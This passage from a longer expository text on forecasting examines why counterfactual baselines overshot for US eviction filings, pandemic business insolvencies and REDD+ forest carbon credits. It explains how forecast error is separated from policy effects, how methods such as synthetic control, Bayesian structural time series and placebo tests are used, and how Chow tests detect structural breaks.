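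A trend-based forecast would have started from past filings. This one started from a survey in which the Census Bureau asked renters how confident they were of paying next month's rent. Shaw and Gilman (2020), in *National Eviction Risk Projections*, describe how the Aspen Institute, a think tank, and the COVID-19 Eviction Defense Project produced the lower figure:

1. They classed a household as at risk if it had slight or no confidence that it could pay next month's rent, or had failed to pay last month's on time.
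2. They assumed that a fifth of poorer renters lived in subsidised housing and faced no risk in 2020.
3. They spread the onset of new cases over the rest of the year by assumption, with half of the households that had lost income but were still up to date becoming at risk in the next month, a quarter in the month after, and so on.
4. They multiplied the resulting 12.6 million households by 2.3 people each, which gave 29 million people.

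The advisory firm Stout reached the upper figure by adding some of the renters who reported "moderate" confidence. That raised the count to more than 17 million households and up to 40 million people.

This calculation does not use past eviction filings, so a moratorium could not break its link to the historical series. Shaw and Gilman also note that not every family that runs out of money goes through a legal eviction. The number is a count of people at risk, so dividing it by court filings would not give a meaningful overestimation ratio. In December 2020 the same two organisations still estimated that 22 to 29 million people were at risk, while filings were well below normal.

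The distinction soon got lost. The National Low Income Housing Coalition, one of the organisations behind the research, titled its press release *30-40 Million People in America Could Be Evicted from Their Homes* (2020), and newspapers repeated the 40 million figure for months.

The risk count itself was probably too high. In *What Happened to the Eviction Tsunami?*, Panfil and Spievack (2022) conclude that 40 million was likely far too many, and acknowledge that one of them had predicted a wave of evictions. They argue that worried people may report low confidence in paying the rent even when they can pay it. They also object to counting renters who had no arrears. In the survey data, 32.5 percent of renters had slight or no confidence, but only 13.9 percent both lacked confidence and were already behind. They estimate that this narrower group included about 6 million households and 14 million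 people, less than half the low end of the original estimate. Payment records, which covered only part of the market, suggested at the time that most tenants were still paying.

Stout's second estimate is easier to compare with court data. Benfer and colleagues quote it as 11.6 million eviction filings in the following four months, more than nine times the usual pace. The estimates in *US Eviction Filing Patterns in 2020* imply only about 1.1 million filings in nine and a half months, in counties that are home to some 90 percent of renters. But less than a month after the warning, the CDC banned many evictions, and the Aspen Institute announced that the order cited its research. The warning described a future without intervention and helped bring the intervention about, so the low number of filings can't show how accurate the warning would have been if the government had done nothing.

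For these reasons the warning is poor evidence about trend-based forecasts. A forecast that extended past filings would have predicted a roughly normal year, about twice the actual number. The warning implied a year several times worse than normal, and the doubts about it concern survey answers and the definition of risk. Counting it as an overshoot would greatly exaggerate the problem with trend-based forecasts.

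### Business insolvencies

Official insolvency figures count companies that enter a legal procedure because they can no longer pay their debts. Insolvencies usually rise in a recession, but in 2020 they fell in most countries despite the deepest global recession in decades. Two large credit insurers had forecast a sharp increase. Such insurers compensate suppliers whose customers fail to pay, so they follow insolvencies closely.

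In September 2020, Atradius forecast in *2020 insolvencies forecast to jump due to Covid-19* (2020) that insolvencies worldwide would be 26 percent higher in 2020 than in 2019. Six months later, in *2021* (2021), it estimated that they had fallen by 14 percent. Euler Hermes, part of the Allianz group, had forecast a 17 percent rise, according to Allianz's *The insolvency time bomb*. It reported a 12 percent fall in *After two years of decline, global insolvencies to rise in 2022* (2021).

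Comparing these errors with the eviction figures requires converting growth rates into levels. With 2019 insolvencies set at 100, Atradius forecast 126 and later reported 86, a ratio of 1.47. For Euler Hermes the levels are 117 and 88, a ratio of 1.33. These ratios are much smaller than most of the eviction ratios, but they are for a worldwide annual total, where opposite errors in different countries could have cancelled out. Atradius's errors did not cancel out, because its forecasts for all 31 national markets it covered were too high.

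Both insurers did more than extend a trend. Atradius based its forecast on the expected fall in GDP and each country's insolvency elasticity, the percentage change in insolvencies for each one percent change in GDP. This relationship did not hold in 2020. A forecast of no change would have given a ratio of only 1.16, so most of Atradius's error came from the rise it added because of the recession.

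A milder recession than expected explains little of the overshoot. Atradius had assumed that world GDP would shrink by 4.5 percent, and its March estimate was 3.7 percent. If the forecast rise in insolvencies had been proportional to the contraction, correcting the GDP figure would have lowered the forecast rise from 26 to about 21 percent and the ratio from 1.47 to 1.41.

Atradius took the policies into account. In its September report, it noted that insolvencies had already fallen by 20 to 40 percent in the United Kingdom, Spain and France in the first half of the year, and attributed the fall to government support and changes in insolvency law. Some countries had suspended insolvency proceedings, and others had raised the amount of debt needed to start them. Atradius assumed that governments would phase out the support gradually, that the courts would reopen and that insolvencies would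 surge before the end of the year. Euler Hermes also knew that state aid was delaying insolvencies, and warned that withdrawing the aid too quickly would add another 5 to 10 percentage points to the increase.

The annual ratio therefore understates the error in the forecast for the months still ahead. If France had 100 insolvencies in 2019, split evenly between the two halves of the year, a fall of 20 to 40 percent leaves 30 to 40 for the first half of 2020. Atradius forecast a full-year rise of 15 percent, which required another 75 to 85 in the second half. The actual full-year total was 60 on this scale, which leaves only 20 to 30. The forecast for the second half was about three to four times the actual number, compared with 1.9 times for the year as a whole.

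The country forecasts show a pattern similar to the one for evictions. The table groups twelve markets by Atradius's description of their insolvency law in 2020.

| Market | Forecast change | Reported change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proceedings suspended or debt threshold raised** | | | |
| France | +15% | −40% | 1.92 |
| Singapore | +12% | −41% | 1.90 |
| Australia | +11% | −41% | 1.88 |
| Belgium | +20% | −32% | 1.76 |
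| Italy | +17% | −29% | 1.65 |
| Spain | +30% | −14% | 1.51 |
| **Few or no legal changes** | | | |
| Netherlands | +34% | −17% | 1.61 |
| United States | +39% | −5% | 1.46 |
| Denmark | +11% | −14% | 1.29 |
| Japan | +14% | −7% | 1.23 |
| Ireland | +19% | +1% | 1.18 |
| Sweden | +9% | −1% | 1.10 |

The average ratio is 1.77 in the upper group and 1.31 in the lower one. But the legal changes cannot be the whole explanation. In September Atradius also counted the United Kingdom among the countries without major legal changes in response to the pandemic, yet the UK's ratio was 1.74. Atradius observed that insolvencies in France and Switzerland stayed low even after the suspension of proceedings had ended, while in Spain they rose steeply in late 2020 although the suspension was still in force. It concluded that wage subsidies, grants and tax relief also played a crucial part.

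Some of the overshoot may have had nothing to do with policy. In Turkey, where Atradius judged government support to be weak, it had forecast a 41 percent rise in insolvencies, but they rose by 14 percent, so the forecast level was 1.24 times the actual level. A recession caused by lockdowns may produce fewer insolvencies for a given fall in output than the earlier recessions Atradius used to estimate its elasticities.

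The two worldwide ratios are not strictly comparable, because Euler Hermes includes China and India, which are not among Atradius's 31 markets. Later revisions also changed the national results. In *Insolvency increases expected amid phase-out of fiscal support* (October 2021), Atradius kept its worldwide figure for 2020 at minus 14 percent but changed Russia's from minus 7 to minus 19, which raises the Russian ratio from 1.45 to 1.67.

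Revisions to the starting year also affect the measured overshoot. Between September 2020 and March 2021, Atradius raised its figure for Spanish insolvencies in 2019 by about 8 percent. The Spanish ratio in the table, 1.51, therefore compares two growth rates that start from different levels. Dividing the level that Atradius forecast for 2020 by the level it reported in March 2021 gives 1.39. Revisions alone can thus put a published percentage error off by a tenth.

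### Germany, with and without the economy in the model

The ifo Institute's *Analysis of Corporate Insolvencies Resulting From the Corona Pandemic* (2021), produced for Germany's Federal Ministry of Finance, estimated after the event how many insolvencies the downturn of 2020 would normally have brought. It used vector autoregressions, in which each of several series depends on the past values of all of them. The estimate was over 20,000, up from about 18,700 in 2019. The actual number was just over 15,800.

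Extending the earlier trend, or assuming no change, would have come closer than the two forecasts that took account of the recession, as the table shows. German insolvencies had been falling for a decade, by an average of 5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 according to Atradius's figures.

| Method | Insolvencies in 2020 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the 5 percent annual decline | 17,800 | 1.12 |
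| Repeat the 2019 figure | 18,700 | 1.18 |
| Atradius's published forecast (+6%) | 19,800 | 1.25 |
| ifo's fitted model | Over 20,000 | 1.27 or more |

Insolvencies fell further than their long decline suggested, as Clemens, Dany-Knedlik and colleagues point out in *Insolvenzgeschehen in Deutschland*, so the trend still overshot. But the methods that used information about the economy did worse than those that ignored it. In 2020 the policies had suspended the relationship between recessions and insolvencies that a forecaster should rely on in normal times. Holtemöller (2021), in *Unternehmensinsolvenzen in Deutschland im Zuge der Corona-Krise*, had the same problem with a more detailed method, because the usual link between output and insolvencies in each sector pointed to a strong increase in insolvencies in the second half of 2020.

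The size of the overshoot also depends on what is measured. Besides the number of insolvencies, ifo modelled the money that creditors were likely to claim in them. Depending on the version of the model, these claims should have risen from 34 billion euros in 2019 to between 60 and 100 billion in 2020. They came to 48 billion, so the ratio of modelled to actual claims was between 1.25 and 2.1. ifo Institute's *Fewer Insolvencies Than Expected in 2020* attributes just under 13 billion euros of the actual claims to the payments firm Wirecard, whose collapse was not an immediate consequence of the pandemic. Without Wirecard, claims would have been about 35 billion euros, almost the same as in 2019, and the ratio would range from 1.7 to 2.9.

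The institute gives two reasons for the gap. From 1 March 2020 the government suspended the legal duty of insolvent companies to file for insolvency, and it paid out support on a scale that the model's historical data did not contain. In ifo's simulations, state aid lowered the risk of insolvency by just under 25 percent on average across the versions of the model. Direct grants to companies, worth more than 40 billion euros, reduced the risk most, by about 40 percent, and lower wage costs reduced it by 18 percent. These percentages come from separate simulations, so they cannot be added together. The institute concluded that suspending the duty to file had also prevented an increase in insolvencies, but it did not quantify that effect.

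## What would have happened without the intervention?

A forecast can miss the outcome by a wide margin and still be a good estimate of the counterfactual. The ifo Institute's model of German insolvencies missed the 2020 total by more than a simple trend did, but it may have come closer to the number of companies that would have failed in such a recession under the usual rules. Comparing the two forecasts with the actual total does not show which was closer to that number, because the policies had changed the total.

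### Forecast error and policy effect

The overestimation ratio combines two quantities. Multiplying and dividing it by the counterfactual separates them:

forecast / outcome = (forecast / counterfactual) × (counterfactual / outcome)

The first factor is the forecast error, measured against what would have happened without the policy. The second is the policy's effect, which depends only on the share of cases suppressed. An analyst can calculate only their product, because each factor includes the counterfactual outcome, which can't be observed.

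In month 72 of the invented court with the rising caseload, the analyst forecast 1,060 filings and landlords filed 530. The forecast is twice the actual number of filings in every row of the next table, but the rows differ in what would have happened without the moratorium.

| Filings without the moratorium | Forecast error | Policy effect | Share suppressed | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
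| 1,272 (20% above the trend) | 0.83 | 2.4 | 58% | 742 |
| 1,060 (on the trend) | 1 | 2 | 50% | 530 |
| 848 (20% below the trend) | 1.25 | 1.6 | 37.5% | 318 |
| 530 (half the trend) | 2 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

A recession could produce the first row. Relief payments that help tenants pay rent could produce the third, since filings would then have fallen somewhat even without the moratorium. In the last row, the moratorium did nothing, and something else, such as a closed courthouse, halved the filings. The analyst could not tell which row is right by collecting more months of data under the moratorium, because each month would show only the product, not the separate factors.

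The two factors can also cancel each other out. If a recession would have doubled filings to 2,120 and the moratorium halved them, landlords would file 1,060 cases, exactly as forecast. An analyst who saw no gap between the forecast and the actual filings would conclude that the policy had no effect, when it had prevented 1,060 cases.

An error in the counterfactual matters less when the policy is strong. In April 2020, eviction filings in 31 American cities were at 8.6 percent of their historical average. If the true counterfactual was 20 percent above or below that average, the share of filings suppressed was 93 or 89 percent, so the conclusion hardly changes. By the autumn, filings were at about 50 percent of the average, and the same uncertainty puts the share suppressed anywhere from 37.5 to 58 percent.

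### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is a historical average. It suits a series with no trend, and averaging each calendar month separately also accounts for seasonal patterns. In the invented court, filings averaged 852.5 over the first 60 months, but 1,060 would have arrived in month 72 without the moratorium. An analyst who used the average would conclude that the moratorium had suppressed 38 percent of filings instead of half.

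Extending the trend removes that error if the growth would have continued without the policy. The risk increases the longer the policy lasts, because a small mistake in the slope adds up month by month.

Neither method allows for a recession. A model that includes economic drivers, such as unemployment and rents, can do so, provided that the old relationship between those drivers and filings would have held without the policy. But the government's measures may also have changed the drivers. Wage subsidies, for instance, keep unemployment down, so a model that uses actual unemployment estimates filings without the moratorium but with the subsidies. That estimate is suitable for judging the effect of the moratorium alone, but not of the whole package.

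Places without the intervention can serve as a baseline because they went through the same shock. If filings rose by 15 percent in similar courts without a moratorium, they would probably have risen by about as much in the court that had one, had it not been imposed. But places that are both similar and untreated are hard to find. Cities that adopt no moratorium may already have weaker tenant protections and more evictions. And once the CDC order took effect in September 2020, every American city was under some restriction.

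### What else moved eviction filings in 2020 and 2021

Two studies from the Federal Reserve system tried to separate the effect of the moratoria from other influences. *How Effective Were National, State, and Local Eviction Moratoria?* (Raajkumar, 2022) uses weekly eviction filings in 31 cities from December 2019 to January 2022, expressed as a percentage of each city's 2015–2019 average for the same week. For each kind of ban, the regression has one indicator for the weeks it was in force and another for the weeks after it expired. A separate indicator covers all weeks after 15 March 2020 to capture the onset of the pandemic. The regression in the table's second column adds controls for unemployment, COVID-19 deaths and time spent at home.

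| Change in filings, in percentage points of the baseline | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Onset of the pandemic | −43.9 | −37.3 |
| Local ban in force | −21.7 | −22.6 |
| State ban in force | −19.7 | −19.9 |
| CARES Act ban in force | −19.6 | −5.7 |
| CDC order in force | −18.6 | −19.5 |

The largest change is associated with the pandemic's onset rather than with any of the bans. Taken at face value, the first column implies that filings without a ban would have been about 56 percent of normal in the spring of 2020. The historical average would then be 1.8 times the counterfactual, and the counterfactual 6.5 times actual filings in April. Multiplying these gives the observed ratio of about 12 between the historical average and actual filings. By this estimate, the bans suppressed 85 percent of filings in April, compared with 91 percent if the historical average is used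 as the counterfactual.

That split probably understates the bans' effect. Many cities and states adopted them just as the pandemic arrived, and Raajkumar acknowledges that this makes the two hard to tell apart. The onset indicator also picks up everything else that changed in March, including court closures and relief payments. Each extra percentage point of unemployment went with filings 1.2 points lower, though in ordinary times one would expect the reverse. Unemployment was highest when courts were closed and relief was most generous, so the coefficient is a poor measure of how job losses alone would have affected evictions.

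The estimated effect of the CARES Act depends heavily on the controls. With them, it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because the ban covered only federally financed properties. Filings were much higher after the ban lapsed, by 29 points without controls and 41 with them. Adding these figures to those for the pandemic's onset gives an estimate of filings without any ban of about 85 to 103 percent of normal from late August 2020, before seasonal and other adjustments. By then the historical average was a far more plausible counterfactual than in April, although the later figures include cases that landlords had postponed.

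Raajkumar argues that, without the CDC order, eviction filings would probably have exceeded their pre-pandemic rate. An earlier Eviction Lab analysis assumed they would have matched it, and estimated that the order prevented about 45 filings a week per 100,000 renter households. Raajkumar's regression gives an estimate of 55 to 59.

The Cleveland Fed study cannot estimate the effect of the CDC order, because its method removes every change common to all places. Raajkumar can estimate it, because he uses only year and calendar-month effects. But his estimate is reliable only if his three control variables capture every other national change while the order was in force, which is hard to achieve for 2020 and 2021.

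The Cleveland Fed can measure only influences that differed between places. Besides the bans, two of these affected eviction filings. One was rental assistance, for which Congress provided nearly $47 billion. In places with their own allocation, helping an additional 1 percent of renters was associated with 17 percent fewer filings over the current and following two months. Filings were then 14 percent higher three to five months after the payments, which fits the programme's rule that landlords who took the money had to hold off evicting for a while. Both estimates are imprecise, the second especially. The announcement of the aid in December 2020 may also have persuaded landlords everywhere to wait, because they could be paid only if the tenant was still living in the home. The study's method could not detect such a national effect.

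The other influence on filings was rents. A 1 percent rise in rents over three months was associated with 2 percent more filings, presumably because a landlord gains more from replacing a tenant when rents are rising. In Hillsborough County, Florida, rents rose more than 40 percent between March 2020 and June 2022. A historical average that was too high a baseline in spring 2020 could therefore have been too low two years later.

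### The Eviction Lab's change of baseline

In May 2025 the Eviction Lab stopped comparing new eviction filings with pre-pandemic years. *A New Baseline* (Johnson, Hartley and Hepburn, 2025) explains that the Lab's tracking system now uses the average of 2023 and 2024. The pre-pandemic comparison was meant to put raw counts in context during the emergency. For example, Franklin County, Ohio, which includes Columbus, recorded 394 filings in May 2020, compared with 1,622 in a typical May before the pandemic.

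Five years later, whether a place appeared to have a problem could depend on the baseline. The table compares the same March 2025 filings with each baseline.

| | Franklin County | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Filings in March 2025 | 1,934 | 1,139 |
| Compared with pre-pandemic years | 19% above | 32% below |
| Compared with 2023 and 2024 | 9% above | 0.3% below |

The new baseline is higher than the old one in 23 of the 45 states and metropolitan areas the system tracks. In Harris and Galveston counties, which include Houston, average monthly filings rose from 4,865 to 6,743. In New York City, they fell from 18,795 to 8,130. Johnson and colleagues attribute the fall in New York to a combination of policy changes and note that filings there had been declining since at least 2019.

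New York's old baseline, an average of 2016 to 2018, was therefore probably already too high when the pandemic began. If so, part of the city's measured overshoot in 2020 would be forecast error. Switching to the new baseline would not correct the 2020 figures, because its 2023 data did not exist in 2020, and the pandemic and its aftermath may have changed the level again.

Comparing filings with the new baseline instead shows whether they are unusual by recent standards. If a policy was already holding filings down in 2023 and 2024, its effect is part of the baseline and does not show up in the comparison, so Philadelphia's 0.3 percent does not mean that policy has no effect there. The Lab still includes the old baselines in its data downloads, so researchers can make both comparisons.

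### Methods for estimating the counterfactual

Interrupted time series analysis uses the pre-policy trend as its counterfactual, so it assumes that nothing else disturbed the outcome around the time the policy began.

The statisticians George Box and George Tiao developed a more flexible version, intervention analysis, in 1975. Their model adds two parts together. One is a noise process, in which each value may depend on earlier values and earlier shocks. The other is the response to the intervention, whose shape the analyst chooses. A common choice lets the effect build up gradually:

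effect this month = ω + δ × effect last month

With ω = −250 and δ = 0.5, a moratorium removes 250 cases in its first month, 375 in the second and 437.5 in the third, and the monthly reduction approaches 500. The analyst must know when the policy began and choose a suitable shape for its effect. The method also assumes that the noise process stays the same, so if a pandemic begins at the same time as the policy, the estimated response includes the pandemic's effect.

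A Bayesian structural time series model represents a series as separate components, such as a slowly changing trend, a seasonal pattern and a regression on related series. The analyst fits it to data from before the policy, then simulates many paths the series could have taken without the policy. The spread of these paths shows the uncertainty. Brodersen and colleagues popularised this approach in 2015. Its key assumption is that the policy does not affect the related series and that their relationship with the outcome stays the same. To estimate how many evictions there would have been without an eviction ban, an analyst might use debt lawsuits as a related series, since court closures and relief payments would affect both. But if landlords who could not evict began suing for unpaid rent instead, the ban would increase the number of debt lawsuits and bias the estimate.

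Analysts can also run a Bayesian model without any related series. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for a policy that raised the outcome. In May 2025, the Chinese social network Weibo began paying users for approved corrections to misleading posts. The researchers projected nine daily measures from the preceding 90 days, using a linear trend, weekday effects and the previous day's deviation. The numbers of contributors and corrections rose far above the projection, while the quality of the corrections stayed close to it. The model doesn't account for outside events, so the effects of any other change at Weibo in those weeks would count as effects of the payments.

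Synthetic control finds a weighted average of untreated places that closely tracked the treated place before the policy, and uses that average as the counterfactual afterwards. Suppose a mix of 50 percent of court A, 30 percent of court B and 20 percent of court C matched the invented court through month 60. If those courts receive 1,400, 900 and 850 filings in month 72, the counterfactual is 700 + 270 + 170 = 1,140. The observed ratio of 2 is then the product of a forecast error of 0.93 and a policy effect of 2.15. Past data determine only the weights, so a recession that hits all four courts correctly raises the counterfactual. The method assumes that the treated court would have responded to new events as the mix did, and that its moratorium did not affect the other courts.

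When a policy reaches everyone at once, no untreated places remain. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, propose a method for this case. For each of n places, the analyst forecasts the outcome from that place's own earlier data, subtracts the forecast from what happened, and averages the differences:

estimated effect = (1/n) × sum of (outcome − forecast)

The individual forecasts can be poor as long as they are right on average, with forecasts that are too high in some places balancing those that are too low in others. Forecasters often accept a little bias in exchange for smaller errors, but here the analyst must avoid bias. Botosaru and colleagues show that simply regressing each series on time gives unbiased forecasts for a wide class of processes, even with few past observations. If the series has a definite trend, the regression must include a trend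 of at least the same order.

Averaging cannot remove an error that every place shares. The method therefore assumes that no unforecastable shock hits all places after the policy starts, but one did in the spring of 2020. The analyst can look for a group that experienced the shock but not the policy, or for another outcome that the shock affected and the policy did not. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the combined effect of the pandemic and the whole government response. Botosaru and colleagues include the pandemic itself in their list of events that reach everyone. A forecast from earlier data is an appropriate counterfactual for this broader question, but the estimate no longer isolates the effect of the moratoria.

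*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) compares the two families of methods. Its real-world example is the police protection that Buenos Aires gave to certain blocks after a terrorist attack in 1994. The guards may have pushed car thieves onto nearby unguarded blocks, so thefts there don't reliably show what would have happened without the guards. Forecasting each block's thefts from its own past avoids this problem, as long as thefts would have stayed stable and predictable without the guards. Celli and colleagues consider that assumption more credible over short periods. But for the eviction bans, it was weakest at the very start, when the pandemic struck.

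### Testing a baseline on earlier dates

Analysts can check a baseline with a placebo test, in which they pretend that the policy began earlier than it did. In the invented court, the analyst chooses month 49 as a false start date, fits the trend to months 1 to 48 and forecasts the next twelve months. No moratorium existed in those months, so the policy factor is 1 and the whole gap between forecast and outcome is forecast error. Repeating the test with other false dates shows how large the errors usually are. If twelve-month forecasts have never missed by more than 10 percent, ordinary forecast error cannot explain a ratio of 2.

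A placebo test can expose a missing trend, a neglected seasonal pattern or a method that tends to forecast too high. It is less informative when it finds no problem. As Botosaru and colleagues put it, placebo estimates close to zero mean there is not enough evidence to reject the assumptions, and in a short, noisy series even a poor baseline may pass.

Most importantly, the test cannot show whether something else changed when the policy began. Eviction filings matched their historical average in early 2020, so the average effectively passed a placebo test. But that match is not evidence of how many cases landlords would have filed in April without the policy, when millions of renters were out of work.

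A second kind of placebo test partly fills this gap by using other places instead of other dates. The analyst applies the method to places without the policy and measures the apparent "effect" there over the same months. Those places also experienced the shock, so large "effects" there show that the method does not handle it well. The test is impossible when the policy covers the whole country.

### Carbon credits, where a high baseline earns money

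Sellers of forest carbon credits have a financial interest in the estimate of the counterfactual. Projects known as REDD+ protect tropical forest and sell credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. The number of credits depends on the forecast of deforestation without the project, called the baseline, minus actual deforestation and an allowance for clearing that moves elsewhere. A higher baseline therefore gives a project more credits to sell.

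Subtracting the outcome magnifies any relative error in the baseline. Suppose a forest loses 100 hectares, would have lost 120 without the project (the counterfactual), and was forecast to lose 180 (the baseline). The baseline is 1.5 times the counterfactual, but the project is credited with saving 80 hectares when it saved 20, which is four times the correct amount. The over-crediting ratio is (baseline − outcome) / (counterfactual − outcome), which becomes very large when the project has little effect.

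West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, compared the baselines of 12 projects with synthetic controls made from similar rural properties. Eleven projects had set their baselines by extending historical deforestation, and all eleven baselines were too high. One reason is that government policy caused a structural break, cutting Brazil's deforestation sharply after 2004. Baselines from the earlier years therefore credited private projects with the government's reduction. Only four projects had consistently less deforestation than their controls, and only one of those differences was larger than placebo tests on other properties would produce by chance. The twelfth project, on the land of the Suruí people, had built its baseline from a simulation with local participation, and its synthetic control lost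 more forest than that baseline predicted.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, then examined projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. None of these countries had experienced a national decline in deforestation like Brazil's, so such a decline could not explain the overestimated baselines. The researchers proposed three other explanations: developers had forecast badly, the rules fixed baselines for ten years, or developers had inflated baselines to sell more credits. The final version, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, covers 26 sites and reports that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. According to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*, only 5.4 million (6.1 percent)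 of the 89 million credits that 18 projects expected to generate by 2020 represented real reductions.

Verra, which certifies these projects, rejected the findings. Its *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) points out that a synthetic control is also an estimate of something unobservable, and that researchers can change the result by choosing different control areas. Some controls were hundreds of kilometres from the project, and two projects had only one control area each. Verra also argues that developers choose forests because of a local threat, which distant forests with similar slopes and tree cover may not share.

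Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed case against the study in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of them work for a company that maps forests from satellite data, and one sits on a Verra advisory group, but their objections are specific enough to check. For one project in Congolese rainforest, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. Removing one step from the selection of control areas reversed the result for seven projects. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

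Mitchard and colleagues also show that a placebo test can be too easy to pass. West and colleagues tested each synthetic control on years before the project began and accepted it if the final gap was below 0.5 percent of the project's area. Ten of the areas had lost less than 0.5 percent of their forest in all the years before the project, so their controls could pass with an error of 100 percent. Mitchard and colleagues set two stricter conditions. The largest gap had to stay below a fifth of the area's total deforestation, and the error in the test years had to be less than five times the error in the years used for fitting. Only 6 of 30 controls met both conditions.

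Another objection is that errors in satellite data make a project's effect look smaller than it is. If satellites detect a share d of real deforestation and wrongly flag a share f of standing forest as cleared, an area of size A that truly loses D hectares appears to lose dD + f(A − D). The difference in apparent loss between two such areas of the same size is therefore (d − f) times the true difference. For wet tropical forest, with d = 0.83 and f = 0.002, a study would understate a project's effect by 17 percent. For drier African woodland, Mitchard and colleagues put the figure at 89 percent.

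Finally, they found two calculation errors, and correcting them raises the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent. One error was comparing the savings with the credits developers had predicted instead of the smaller number they had issued. Verra made the same complaint about press coverage of the research. The correction is fair, but it does not remove the underlying problem, because issued credits still depend on the baseline.

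These criticisms seriously weaken the estimates for individual projects, but they do not show that the baselines were sound, because other methods lead to a similar overall conclusion. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* matched small plots of forest inside 40 projects with similar plots elsewhere and found 47 percent less deforestation inside. This result is much more favourable to the projects, but the reductions were still small in absolute terms and well short of what developers had claimed.

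Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West, combined six evaluations of 44 projects in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026). Thirty-six projects had reduced deforestation, but together the 44 had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95 percent interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large projects account for much of this, and the mean ratio for a single project was 4.1. The researchers also tested the objection about satellite data. In 36 project areas, their global dataset showed deforestation of 0.26 percent a year, against 0.17 percent in the developers' own maps. This only partly answers the objection, because Mitchard and colleagues had criticised a different dataset, and developers rarely published figures for the reference areas behind their baselines.

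Swinfield and colleagues could trace the sources of the excess for 17 projects. The reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, and so more exposed to clearing. Using them instead of matched controls accounted for about 57 percent of the excess, and the forecasting models accounted for roughly 78 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because differences between satellite maps partly offset them. The shares are very uncertain, but they suggest that choosing the wrong comparison area added about as much to the excess as extrapolating poorly from the past.

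Verra's point about local threats is harder to dismiss, because no dataset records every reason someone might clear a forest. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) asked how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain the over-crediting. In their sample of 23 projects, developers had claimed 3.9 times the estimated savings, although five had claimed too little. The strongest known influence was travel time to the nearest city. A hidden influence of equal strength would leave 13 projects with inflated claims. One twice as strong would reconcile the claims of 15 of the 23 projects with the estimates, and one three times as strong would leave 6 with inflated claims. The conclusion therefore depends on how plausible such an influence is, and Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues say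 nobody has identified one.

High baselines alone do not show whether developers inflated them deliberately, but the rules left room for it. Developers could choose among several approved methods, and Swinfield and colleagues found that for most projects another approved method, or different settings, could have given a more credible figure. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a check of how well nine projects' simulation models reproduced past deforestation. The best score was 11.7 percent, and three were below 1 percent. West and colleagues also concede that no single method of estimating the counterfactual afterwards is definitive.

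Under newer rules, independent data providers, not the sellers, set a baseline for a whole jurisdiction from its average deforestation over the previous five or six years. Sellers can no longer choose the reference area, but the providers still assume that recent conditions will continue. Swinfield and colleagues report that deforestation in untreated jurisdictions has differed from such predictions by as much as 100 percent. They would prefer to issue credits only afterwards, by comparing the results with what happened in similar forests. West and colleagues noted in the Amazon study that developers would then not know in advance how many credits a given reduction in deforestation would earn.

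## How can a forecaster tell that a break has occurred?

Detecting a break as the data arrive is harder than finding one in a finished series. A researcher who studies eviction filings from 2019 to 2025 has many months of data from before and after March 2020. A court's analyst in April 2020 had only a month or so of data from after the change. The analyst would also have had to repeat the check every month, and each check would have added another chance of mistaking noise for a break.

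The difficulty of either task depends mostly on the size of the break relative to the noise. In the invented court with a flat caseload, filings average 1,000 a month. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 filings and is unrelated from one month to the next, a drop of 500 is ten times the usual noise, while a drop of 50 is no larger than an ordinary monthly fluctuation.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

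The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a known date in 1960. The analyst fits the same model three times: to the whole series, to the part before the date and to the part after it. If nothing changed, fitting the two parts separately reduces the errors only slightly. The test statistic is:

F = [(S − S1 − S2) / k] / [(S1 + S2) / (n1 + n2 − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors when one model covers all the data, and S1 and S2 are the sums for the two parts. The parts contain n1 and n2 months, and k is the number of coefficients in the model. The numerator of F measures how much the split improves the fit, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. Without a break, F averages about 1, and for a model with one coefficient and five or six years of monthly data, it exceeds 4 only 5 percent of the time.

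In the invented court, the model is a single average, so k is 1. With 60 months of earlier data, a drop of 500 typically gives an F of about 98 after one month. A drop of 50 typically gives an F of about 3 after three months, 4.6 after five and 10 after twelve, so the analyst would usually need five months or more to detect it.

### Searching for unknown dates

The threshold of 4 is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. If the analyst calculates F for every possible date and reports the largest value, that value will often exceed 4 by chance. The correct threshold for the largest value is nearly 9 if the search leaves out 15 percent of the data at each end. With this higher threshold, a drop of 50 typically takes eleven months to find instead of five. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counted tests for a break at an unknown date,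 and methods for estimating that date, among the three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years.

*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reports simulations in which one version of the test became less likely to detect a shift in the average as the shift grew, until it had almost no chance of detecting it. That version estimates the noise from a model without a break, so a very large shift makes the series look extremely noisy.

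A temporary moratorium produces two breaks, so a search for only one may miss much of the change. Suppose there are 1,000 filings a month for 60 months, 500 a month for the next 16 and 1,000 a month for the 24 after that. Allowing for the best single break, after month 60, removes only 29 percent of the squared variation around the overall average, while allowing for both breaks removes all of it.

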